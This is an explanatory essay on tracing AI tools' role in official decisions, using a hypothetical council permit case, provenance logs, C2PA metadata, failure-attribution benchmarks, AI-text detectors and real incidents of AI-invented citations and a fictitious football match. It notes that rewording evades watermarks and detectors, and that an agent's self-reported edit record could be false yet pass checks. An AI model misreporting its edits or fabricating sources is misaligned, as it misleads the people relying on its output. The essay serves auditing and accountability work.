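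The council could also keep the sources separate for longer by having the caseworker give tool B the draft memo one paragraph at a time. The log would then link each polished paragraph to a single earlier one. Only the paragraph about walking would descend from tool A, and the lineage of the therapist's findings would be recorded separately. Tool B might write less fluently without seeing the whole memo, and a paragraph that already mixed sources would remain ambiguous. Still, the cautious rule would mark perhaps one paragraph in twenty as descending from tool A, instead of the entire document.

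### Records inside editors and code tools

Reactant, the writing system that Xiao built, divides the work even more finely by recording each request to an AI agent separately. The writer places an instruction such as "edit: shorten" beside a passage, and an agent carries it out. The software stores the exact request, the text before and after, and the agent's own list of the words it added, deleted or transformed from earlier ones.

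The software accepts the list only if its changes turn the old text into the new one. This check does not verify that the agent described its edit correctly. When "recieved" becomes "received", the stored link between the two words is the agent's own claim, and a false link could also pass the check. The link is still evidence that a later comparison of the two versions could not provide.

Xiao demonstrated the system on the introduction to its own paper, which the lab had partly written with Reactant. Clicking the word "faster" in one sentence shows the request that introduced it and the wording it replaced. Earlier requests had drafted the argument, then added a citation to support it, then corrected the citation. The finished paragraph doesn't show this order, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether the evidence came before the claim.

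Three researchers, all colleagues of Xiao's and experienced paper writers, then used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests across three or more projects. One traced a puzzling passage to a student's vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change a second file. Another usually asked an AI agent why a sentence read as it did, then checked the explanation against the stored versions. Xiao gathered these accounts mainly in informal conversations and did not compare Reactant with other tools. The accounts are evidence that interested researchers find such records useful, but a caseworker with a queue of applications might not write an instruction for every edit.

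Of the 62 recorded states in the introduction's history, 38 came from requests to an AI agent, one was the starting text and 23 contained changes made outside Reactant. Reactant can detect that the text changed between two requests, but not whether someone typed the new words or pasted them from elsewhere, so it would put text from an unconnected chatbot in the same category as a person's own writing.

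Programmers have long kept detailed histories of their code. Most use Git, which saves successive versions of a project as commits, each with an author and an identifier. Agent Trace, an open format that the AI coding company Cursor proposed in early 2026, can also record whether a person or an AI system wrote a range of lines, which model was involved and which conversation produced them.

Routine cleanup of Git history can detach such records from the code. Suppose an AI agent writes 40 lines in one commit and a programmer corrects ten of them in the next. Before merging the work into the main project, the programmer squashes the two commits into one. The history now contains a single 40-line commit under the programmer's name, and it no longer shows which lines the programmer corrected. Rebasing, which reapplies commits on top of a newer version of the project, keeps the commits separate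 but gives each a new identifier, so a record attached to an old identifier refers to a version outside the main history.

Software can reattach the records by matching identical lines, but this fails for lines that someone has changed. An office that files only the final memo does much the same as squashing. If the council deletes the draft, it loses the only version in which the caseworker's words and tool B's words were still separate.

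### Metadata that travels with a file

Records in an editor or a project folder stay behind when someone emails the memo to another organisation. Signed metadata is meant to travel with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record, called a manifest, lists actions, such as creating or editing the file, and ingredients, which are earlier files that went into it and may have manifests of their own. The software that makes the manifest signs it cryptographically and includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the content that no longer matches if the content changes.

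If tool A had exported its summary as a PDF with a manifest, and tool B had used that file to write the memo, tool B's manifest could list the PDF as an ingredient. Someone who received only the memo could then learn that tool A had been involved. But a manifest listing three ingredients, like a log listing three inputs, would not show how tool B combined them.

The EU's code of practice on marking AI content calls for providers to add digitally signed, time-stamped metadata. It names no standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA meets the description. Providers that sign the code agree to retain existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their AI system transforms content that carries them. Tool B's provider could therefore be expected to preserve the manifest of a file that tool B received.

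In the parking case, tool B received no such file. The caseworker copied plain text from the summary, which transferred the characters but not the manifest, because the manifest is part of the PDF. C2PA supports PDFs and common office formats, and recent versions of the specification also allow a manifest to be embedded in plain text as invisible characters. Those characters could survive if someone copied the entire summary into a program that preserved them. They would be lost if the caseworker retyped the text, and might be lost if the caseworker copied only one paragraph. Any edit would also break the match between the text and the signed hash.

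Signed metadata and watermarks therefore fail under different conditions. Pasting text removes the metadata but leaves a watermark intact, while a careful rewrite saved in the same file could keep the metadata but erase most of the watermark. This is a practical reason to treat watermarks, as Phan and colleagues do, as one part of a system that also includes metadata, signatures and access logs.

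### Why a complete log still needs interpretation

Even if the council had logged every step, someone would still have to work out which step caused the wrongful refusal. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in teams of AI agents, whose logs can contain every message. It introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 agent teams. For each log, a judge has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Nian and colleagues later used the benchmark to test their keyed marks for agents.

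Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. Language models did much worse, with best accuracies of 53.5% in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% in identifying the step where the error occurred. Including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the leading reasoning models of the time, made little difference to the conclusion.

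Later results on the same logs are somewhat better. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method where a model reads a log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In three set-ups, the method identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. Narrowing a long log to a seven-step range could save a reviewer a lot of reading.

A judge can name the right agent without understanding what went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the logs from a hand-built system, but the right step in only 6.9%. Those logs involved 5.7 agents on average, so a judge could pick the right one for a bad reason. If the council's log analysis blamed tool A, the reason might be the missing letter or merely the summary's style.

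Stronger models have narrowed the gap. *CatchBench* (2026) used the Who&When procedure that gives the judge the whole log at once, but cut each step to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in about half. The best method that did not use a language model scored 21%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which can probably score higher.

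The labels are part of the difficulty. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that decisive errors tend to occur at certain positions in a log. A method can therefore score well by guessing a likely position, so the paper reports only the improvement over such guesses. It also cites studies arguing that there is often no single decisive step.

In the parking case, for example, tool A left out the consultant's letter, the caseworker did not open the file, tool B may have made a tentative sentence sound firm, and the manager did not ask for the evidence. Correcting the summary, checking the file or asking one question might each have prevented the refusal. Under Who&When's definition, the error is tool A's because it came first. That definition is a convention for labelling logs, and a council that adopted it could overlook its own staff's two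 chances to catch the mistake.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids disputed labels by using deliberately inserted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested only on the runs with several agents because models already identify nearly all of the errors in single-agent runs. Errors in an office decision are harder to identify than those in a single-agent run because several people and tools contribute and more than one of them may be at fault.

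Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log can never distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. To establish the cause, an investigator has to return to a saved point in the process, change only the suspected part of the history and rerun the rest. In the parking case, the investigator would restore the letter to the summary and repeat the later steps.

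A saved state can look complete when it is not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed procedure. At a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at a rate of 20%, 20 did. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. A council that might want to rerun tool A should therefore keep the exact input, prompt, model version and settings as well as the summary. Even then, the rerun may not produce the same text, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests.

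### What never reaches the record

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting lineage information. Programmers can build recording into an application, which captures only the events they thought to include. An operating system or cloud platform can instead monitor all the data that moves through it. This captures events nobody planned for, but it produces a huge volume of records and misses anything that happens outside the platform. If the caseworker asked a chatbot on a personal phone to improve a paragraph and typed the result into the memo, neither method would record the chatbot's involvement.

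Retyping breaks the link even when both tools are inside the system. Suppose the caseworker reads tool A's summary on one screen and types "she manages about a hundred metres on foot" on another. The log would contain the summary and, separately, a sentence typed by a person. Someone might reconnect them later by comparing the texts, but the log wouldn't show that the sentence came from the summary. The council would be misled if it took a log of keystrokes as proof that the claim was the caseworker's own.

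Reading leaves even less evidence. The system may record that the manager opened the memo at 10:02 and closed it at 10:04, but not which paragraphs he read. It may also have no record that he saw the summary on a colleague's screen or heard its main point in a meeting. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot observe what employees think or intend and that people may have to add such information by hand. The caseworker could note "walking distance taken from AI summary, file not checked" when writing the memo. If written then and not later from memory, the note would take a few seconds and give a reviewer more information than most automatic logs.

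More complete records also create more risk for the applicant. A log that stores every prompt to tool A contains a second copy of her medical file, perhaps on a supplier's server and open to staff who have no part in her case. Reactant stores hashes of the files an agent used as context, which limits this kind of copying. The council could later use the hash of the consultant's letter to confirm that a letter in its files was the one tool A received. But a hash cannot restore the letter, so if the council had deleted its own copy, nobody could check what the summary left out.

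The council therefore has to decide how long to keep the sources as well as the log, within whatever period the law requires. Several organisations may hold parts of the same record and delete them at different times. If tool A's provider deletes its prompts after 30 days and the applicant appeals after 60, the council may have its own drafts and tool B's complete log but no evidence of what tool A was asked to do.

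Singh and colleagues add that the records may implicate the people and organisations who keep them. That gives them a reason to leave things out, although a good record can also clear someone of blame. Signatures and secure logs can reveal later changes to an entry, but not an event that nobody entered. The council could partly remedy this by copying how Reactant handles outside edits. When the text has changed and no recorded request explains the change, the software labels the interval as unexplained, so a later reader doesn't mistake a gap in the record for evidence that no AI tool was involved.

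## Reconnecting edited text to its source

Suppose the log of the parking case has a gap between tool A's summary and the draft memo, and the caseworker's rewrite left too little of the watermark to detect. If the council kept the texts, it can still search stored AI outputs for one that resembles the memo in meaning, or trace each sentence of the memo to the documents in the case file. It can also run a detector that looks for the general style of AI text and needs no watermark key.

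### Matching against stored outputs

Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that a provider store everything its model writes (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). An encoder turns each stored output into a vector. When someone submits a text, the software encodes it the same way, finds the most similar stored vector and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

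With 15 million stored outputs and a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased outputs in a set drawn from old books and 80.4% in a set drawn from Wikipedia. Both figures are well above the rates at which word-based watermarks survive one rewrite. Council memos repeatedly cover the same few topics, so they are probably closer to the harder Wikipedia set.

Repeated rewriting weakens the match. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a later experiment in which five successive paraphrases cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that nobody knows whether retrieval missed texts that still meant the same or whether the meaning had changed. If the meaning had changed, finding no match would be correct, since little of the AI system's content would be left.

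Passage length also matters. One of the encoders Krishna and colleagues used averages the vectors of a text's tokens. If the caseworker had pasted tool A's 400-token summary into the 2,000-token memo, the summary would supply only a fifth of the memo's average. The council would therefore need to split the memo into passages and search for each one. But a short passage such as "the applicant does not meet the criteria" resembles thousands of outputs about other people.

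False matches also become more likely as the store grows. Suppose a human-written text has a 1% chance of falsely matching something in a store of 15 million outputs. A store of 1.5 billion is 100 times larger, so if the threshold stays the same and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The provider could raise the threshold, but the search would then miss more real paraphrases.

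According to the survey, only the model's owner can run this kind of search, because it requires all of the model's outputs. That is true for checking whether a model ever wrote something similar, but the council's question is narrower. If the council saved tool A's summary, it can compare the memo with that text without the provider's help or searching other people's medical summaries. This comparison would not detect text from a chatbot whose output the council never stored.

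### Similarity without direction

Limiting the search to one case removes most chance matches, but tool A, the therapist and the caseworker all described the same hip, so their texts would be similar even if none was based on another.

Krishna and colleagues trained their paraphrasing model on different English translations of the same foreign novels, and these translations show how strong this effect can be. Two translations of one paragraph have an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.09 for random paragraphs from the same book. The translators didn't need to see each other's work to produce that similarity, because they had the same original. Krishna and colleagues consider a paraphrase to have kept its meaning if it scores above 0.76. Text that a caseworker wrote straight from the medical file might therefore score as high as a paraphrase of tool A's summary.

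A similarity score is also the same in both directions, so it does not show which text was based on the other. If the caseworker's notes were already in the file when tool A read it, tool A may have paraphrased the caseworker. Reliable dates can rule out copying from a later text, but they cannot show whether the later text was copied from the earlier one or both drew on a common source.

A mistake that appears in both the summary and the memo is better evidence that the caseworker used the summary than a correct fact that appears in both. The file records that the applicant walked 100 metres in a test, so a caseworker could have found that fact without the summary. But the file doesn't support the summary's claim that the applicant "can walk 100 metres". Suppose 80% of caseworkers who used the summary would repeat that claim, and 10% of those who used only the file would make it themselves.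 If the council had thought it equally likely that the caseworker used the summary or only the file, finding the claim in the memo would raise the probability that the caseworker used the summary to 89%. A correct fact that both groups would report equally often would leave it at 50%. Editors of old manuscripts use shared copying errors in much the same way to work out which scribes copied from which.

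### Tracing sentences to their sources

Besides finding a similar passage, a reviewer usually needs to know which sentences in the file support a given sentence in the memo, and how the writer used them. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this task, built from 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese, most of them from summaries and answers about news, government reports and meetings. For each sentence, a model has to find the source sentences and label its relation to each one as quotation, compression, inference or "other", which includes negation. GPT-4o produced a first set of labels, which eight graduate students spent about 510 hours checking and correcting.

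A memo might say, "The applicant has arthritis of the hip and can walk 100 metres." The diagnosis might be a quotation from a doctor's letter. The walking distance is an inference, because it generalises from one test. A model that found only the test and labelled its relation to the sentence as compression would have named a correct source, but it would have missed the doctor's letter and identified neither relation correctly.

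The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an F1 score of about 65% for finding sources and 39% for also getting the relation right. About 74% of the sources it named were correct, and it found 59% of the true ones. It got these results in the better set-up, where search software first picked out candidate sentences. Without this step, the model's overall score fell from 51% to 10%. But the search passed on only about 77% of the true sources, so the model could not find the rest. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

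Sentences that combine many sources seem to be harder to trace completely. Gemini found 46% of the source sentences for text written from a single Chinese document, which had about seven sources per sentence, and 69% for text written from several Chinese documents, which had about three. Zhu and colleagues do not report scores by number of sources, and the single documents included long meeting transcripts, so length may explain part of the gap. In both groups, more than three-quarters of the sources Gemini identified were correct. A council can expect a trace of a merged sentence to be mostly right but incomplete. If the trace included the therapist's report but missed tool A's summary, the sentence would appear to have only a human source.

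Models had particular trouble recognising inferences. With the search step, GPT-4o labelled 299 of 672 inferences correctly and called 311 compression. In the parking case, the same mistake would present "can walk 100 metres" as a fair summary of the test. Some of the disagreement comes from the categories, because the paper's definitions place paraphrase under compression while its list of detailed labels places it under quotation. The annotators' agreement on relations was between 0.49 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

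The relation can still provide a clue about direction. Suppose the council includes both the medical file and tool A's summary among the possible sources. The memo's claim about walking would match the summary as a quotation and the test in the medical file as an inference. Quotation is the closer relation, which suggests that the caseworker took the claim from the summary.

TROVE contains no invented statements, so its scores do not show how often a model would name a source for a sentence that has none. A trace that starts from the memo also cannot find omissions. To look for them, the council could list the documents in the file that the trace did not link to any sentence. That list would include the consultant's letter, perhaps along with appointment reminders and blank forms.

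### Detectors that need no key

If the council has no stored output to compare, it can try a detector trained on the differences between human and AI text. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on texts with increasing amounts of AI editing. They took 15,722 human-written essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts and had language models edit each one eight times. The first edit polished 15% of the sentences. Later edits paraphrased, restyled, shortened or expanded a growing share, until the eighth covered every sentence. Each edit started from the previous version, so some sentences were edited all eight times.

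Each text has nine versions, including the original. A detector's results on the original show how often it flags human writing, and its results on the last version show how often it flags text that AI has edited throughout. Of the four kinds of text, government reports are the closest to a council memo. The detectors in the table were not trained on the benchmark.

| Detector | What it labels | Flagged in human reports | Flagged in fully AI-edited reports |
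|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Documents | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Documents | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| GenAI-Sentence | Sentences | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sentences | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sentences | 3.6% | 30.7% |
| DAMASHA | Words | 20.6% | 32.5% |
| GigaCheck | Spans of text | 1.5% | 11.2% |

None of these detectors would be much use to the council. Fast-DetectGPT flagged human reports more than twice as often as edited ones, and GenAI-Sentence flagged about four in five sentences regardless of who had written them. The prompted models, Gemini and Claude, rarely flagged human sentences in reports but missed at least two-thirds of the edited ones.

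False positive rates also varied greatly by type of text. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 3.6% of human sentences in reports and 47% in scientific abstracts. RADAR flagged hardly any reports but 29% of human essays.

More AI editing did not always make detection easier. Claude Haiku's F1 score for edited sentences in reports fell from 17% to 13% when the share of edited sentences rose from 40% to 50%, then rose to 34% at 60%. The edits that brought the share to 50% shortened sentences, while those that brought it to 60% expanded them. When Bsharat and colleagues held the share constant, shortening was still generally harder to detect than expansion, probably because it adds fewer of the model's own words. Tool B would leave less evidence if it shortened the memo's sentences than if it expanded them.

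The benchmark is harsh on the detectors in some respects. It counts every word of a selected sentence as AI text, even if the model only corrected the grammar. The prompt for Gemini and Claude asked them to separate human-written from AI-generated sentences, so labeling a lightly polished sentence as human could be reasonable. Bsharat and colleagues also ran these models with minimal reasoning and did not include Pangram, which did far better on human prose in Desai and colleagues' tests. Sentence detectors trained on the benchmark were generally more stable, though their performance still varied with the type of text and the editing model.

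Scoring the amount of editing avoids some of the problems of yes-or-no labels. EditLens estimates how much AI editing has changed a human draft, without seeing that draft. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher ones as AI-generated. As with any detector, the council would need to test the 0.16 cut-off on its own memos from before it had AI tools.

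*MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then separately estimates how much of a text AI has edited and how heavily. Multiplying the two gives an overall score. If tool B completely rewrote a fifth of the memo, the score would be about 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Lightly editing the whole memo might give the same score, 1 × 0.2. The overall score has a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.94 with EditLens, so the two methods order texts similarly, but they could share the same errors.

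MixDetect's score hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, but it falls when a person edits AI text. The caseworker's rewrite of tool A's summary would therefore lower the score but keep the claim about 100 metres.

Single words are easy to look for, but they can be weak evidence of AI editing when AI edited few of the texts. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. If AI had edited only 5% of the council's memos, and "consequently" were 21 times as frequent in those, about half of its uses would still be in memos that AI hadn't edited.

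### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that staff had prepared with the help of AI. One order, by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Senator Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors that the company's lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that its cited sources did not contain, quoted passages missing from the cited decisions, and said courts had denied motions they had granted.

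Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. In a separate letter, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

Lawyers found such errors by tracing sentences by hand, checking the orders against their supposed sources. They did not need to show that anyone had used AI. The letter from CorMedix's lawyer did not mention possible AI use, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

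The evidence of AI use came from people. An unnamed source told Reuters that a temporary assistant in Neals's court had used an AI platform. In October, Neals (2025) confirmed that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and without telling anyone. The law school had also contacted the judge to say that the intern had broken its rules. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the court's docket for a draft. This account came three months after the order, because in August Wingate had called the errors clerical and declined to explain further.

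Neither judge's letter mentions a watermark, a detector or a log, or explains how the judge learned of the AI use. The errors had raised suspicion because AI systems are well known for inventing quotations. But a careless clerk could also put the wrong parties in an order by reusing an old one. The staff accounts identified the tool and what it was used for, and said both orders were early drafts that had skipped the usual review. But these accounts come second-hand from judges who had a reason to present the mistakes as lapses in procedure.

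A detector of AI wording might have found nothing in the CorMedix opinion. OpenAI had not yet begun to watermark ChatGPT's text, and Neals describes the intern's use as research. If the intern rewrote the results in their own words, even a perfect detector would have found little. Looking up the quotations would still have exposed the errors.

The judges' letters show that matching text alone cannot establish who copied whom. Both judges explain that the order was an early draft and then write, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Other sentences are nearly identical too. Neals's letter is dated 20 October and Wingate's 21 October, so Wingate's chambers could have copied from Neals's letter. But both judges were answering similar questions and writing to the same court administrator, so they might equally have worked from shared advice or a common draft.

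After the withdrawals, Neals issued a written ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, which had previously been banned only verbally. The intern had broken the verbal ban without anyone in chambers noticing, so the written ban still depends on staff to obey it or admit that they did not. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the judiciary's interim guidance instructs staff to verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

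Under Wingate's remedy, a second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final version. This does not require knowing who used AI. If the council did the same, the manager would find the walking test attached to the memo and could see that the claim about 100 metres was based on one good day. The consultant's letter would still be missing, because the memo does not cite it.

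## Whether the AI output changed the decision

Even if the council proves that the claim "can walk 100 metres" came from tool A, it still doesn't know whether tool A changed the decision. The manager might have refused the permit anyway, or might have skipped the paragraph about walking. The council would have to work out whether the manager would have decided differently without the AI output. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test.

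Whether the AI output changed the decision depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody had summarised the file, the manager might have read all of it and found the consultant's letter. If the caseworker had written the summary, it might have left out the letter too. If tool A had written a complete summary, it would have included the letter. A council deciding whether to keep the tool should compare tool A's summary with one a caseworker would have written. The applicant cares more about the comparison with a complete summary, because it isolates the mistake in her case.

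### When either of two reasons is enough

The counterfactual test can mislead when several inputs would each have been enough for the decision. Suppose the applicant had also failed to prove that she lived in the area, and the manager refused the permit because of both this and the walking claim. Either ground alone would have led to a refusal, so by this test neither made a difference, although together they fully explain the refusal.

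Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so the simple test finds no cause. Their definition therefore allows other facts to change first. If five of the winner's voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. They define an input's degree of responsibility as

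1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the input decisive. A voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, and a voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has 1. An input that isn't a cause has 0. When the manager relies on both grounds, each has 1/2, because the other ground would have to disappear before it became decisive.

The definition also covers cases where one cause acts before another can. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0. Similarly, if the manager notices the missing proof of address and refuses without reading the medical paragraphs, the walking claim has a degree of responsibility of 0. The memo and the refusal letter could be identical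 in both versions of the case, so the council would need to know what the manager read.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy's score depends on which changes the model allows. People who agree on what happened could therefore still calculate different degrees of responsibility. The paper also warns that the measure does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

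### A panel with one AI vote

The formula is easiest to apply to a vote, because everyone knows how the votes produce the result. Suppose the council replaces the manager with a panel of two officials and an AI system that decides by majority vote.

If the panel refuses the permit 2–1 and the AI system is in the majority, changing its vote would reverse the decision. It and the official who voted with it each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the panel refuses 3–0, one official would have to switch before the AI system's vote became decisive, so k is 1 and its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

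These figures add up to 2 in the 2–1 refusal and 1.5 in the 3–0 refusal, so they are not shares of the decision. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that add up to 1. Each voter's share is the fraction of possible voting orders in which that voter's vote settles the result. In a 3–0 refusal, the second vote settles it. Each voter comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

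| Panel's decision | AI vote's degree of responsibility | AI vote's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal 2–1, AI system votes to refuse | 1 | 1/2 |
| Refusal 3–0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Refusal 2–1, AI system votes to grant | 0 | 0 |

Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. That makes it a reasonable way to describe a panel, but the numbers are only as accurate as the model of how the panel reached its decision.

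When applied only to votes, both measures understate the AI system's role if it also influenced the officials. Suppose it wrote the summary that both officials read, and both would have voted to grant the permit if the summary had mentioned the consultant's letter. The panel refuses 3–0. The AI system's vote still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/3, because changing that vote alone would leave a 2–1 refusal. But mentioning the letter would have changed both officials' votes and reversed the decision, so the summary has a degree of responsibility of 1.

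In practice, the council would not know whether the summary swayed the officials. Suppose each official had a 30% chance of being swayed, independently of the other. Suppose also that the AI system, like any swayed official, would have voted to grant after a complete summary. The chance that the summary swayed at least one official is then 51%. In that case, a complete summary would have reversed the refusal, so the summary's degree of responsibility is 1. Otherwise, only the AI system's vote would have changed, and the degree of responsibility is 1/2. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.76.

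Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define degree of blame, but they base the probabilities on what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, the officials' blame for relying on the summary would depend partly on how often they should have expected such summaries to omit something important.

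All these calculations require a model of how the decision depends on its inputs. A majority vote provides one, but there is no formula for determining which facts would have changed a particular manager's mind.

### Influence without AI wording

Experiments can measure influence without such a formula, by comparing groups of people who received different AI output. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The writers then answered a survey about their own attitudes, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

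The survey answers would show the assistant's influence even though they contained none of its wording. Similarly, a caseworker who drafts a memo with a tool that leans towards refusal might later argue for refusal in a meeting. A test of the memo could detect the tool's wording, but nothing in the text would show that the tool had changed the caseworker's opinion.

The experiment is good evidence that writing assistance can shift opinions, but weaker evidence about official decisions, because the participants were discussing a general question and had no file of evidence to check. In Dyevre's review of research on judges, algorithmic risk scores had at most modest effects on decisions. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge can recognise a risk score as advice and discount it, while a writer may experience a suggested sentence as part of their own argument.

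### What people remember about AI help

The council could ask the caseworker and the manager whether tool A influenced them, but the memory experiment Xiao cites suggests they might not remember which ideas came from the tool.

In that experiment, described in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people each came up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped with the wording.

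| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI help | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | AI help | 64.0% |
| AI help | AI help | 79.3% |

People who had put AI ideas into their own words claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have been more accurate. A caseworker who rewords tool A's claim as "she manages about a hundred metres on foot" could make the same mistake.

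The results also suggest that an admission of AI help is more reliable than a denial. In the experiment, half of the ideas that participants wrote up themselves had come from AI. With that mix, "it was my own idea" would be wrong about 40% of the time, and "I had AI help" about 17%. Both figures depend on the share of ideas that came from AI.

People's confidence is a poor guide to which of their memories are right. Participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They also falsely remembered working on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

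A caseworker who spends an hour on one file may remember it better than someone who writes 40 unrelated sentences in a session. But the experiment kept ideas and wording separate, and required participants to copy the chatbot's text when they used it. In an office, people can combine several suggestions with their own thoughts, which could make the sources harder to remember.

Even if the manager remembered every source perfectly, he could not tell whether the AI output influenced his decision, because he, like the asylum officials, could not know what he would have decided from a different document.

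### A football match that never took place

In 2025, a false claim from an AI tool passed through several people at West Midlands Police and into a report about a football match. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group advised Aston Villa not to give the visiting club any tickets for its fans, as the police had recommended. After public criticism and government pressure, the group reconsidered its advice on 24 October.

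In a written report for the 24 October meeting, the police said that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

Guildford (2026), writing to a parliamentary committee as the force's chief constable, described how the claim got into the report. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the country. The manager emailed the result to the commander planning the police operation, who noted it in his plan. The manager repeated it at a planning meeting on 17 September. It appeared in the written report almost seven weeks after the search.

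Inspectors learned about Copilot from an interview. On 1 December, Guildford had told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 14 January, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that another member of the force had clearly told inspectors about the Copilot search and described the error as "an AI hallucination".

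Guildford wrote that he had learned this only on 9 January. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but found that people within the force had disclosed the AI use by 6 January. The wrong accounts seem to have resulted from people failing to pass on information rather than forgetting it. Investigators could confirm the claim's path from the email and the plan once they knew where to look. A watermark would have been little use, because two club names and a date leave almost no choice of words.

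The invented match probably had little effect on the ban. The police report mentioned it only as Maccabi's latest visit, which is hardly a reason to exclude fans, and the match was one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed in the report. The advisory group had already recommended the ban on 16 October, after a spoken briefing that did not include the match. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*, Guildford told MPs the match was "one element" in a document of eight or nine pages. He had a reason to play down the error, but the rest of the evidence supports him on this point.

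The main reason for the ban was the force's account of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024. The committee describes this as the "tipping point". The police had other evidence of risk, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to arm themselves before the match.

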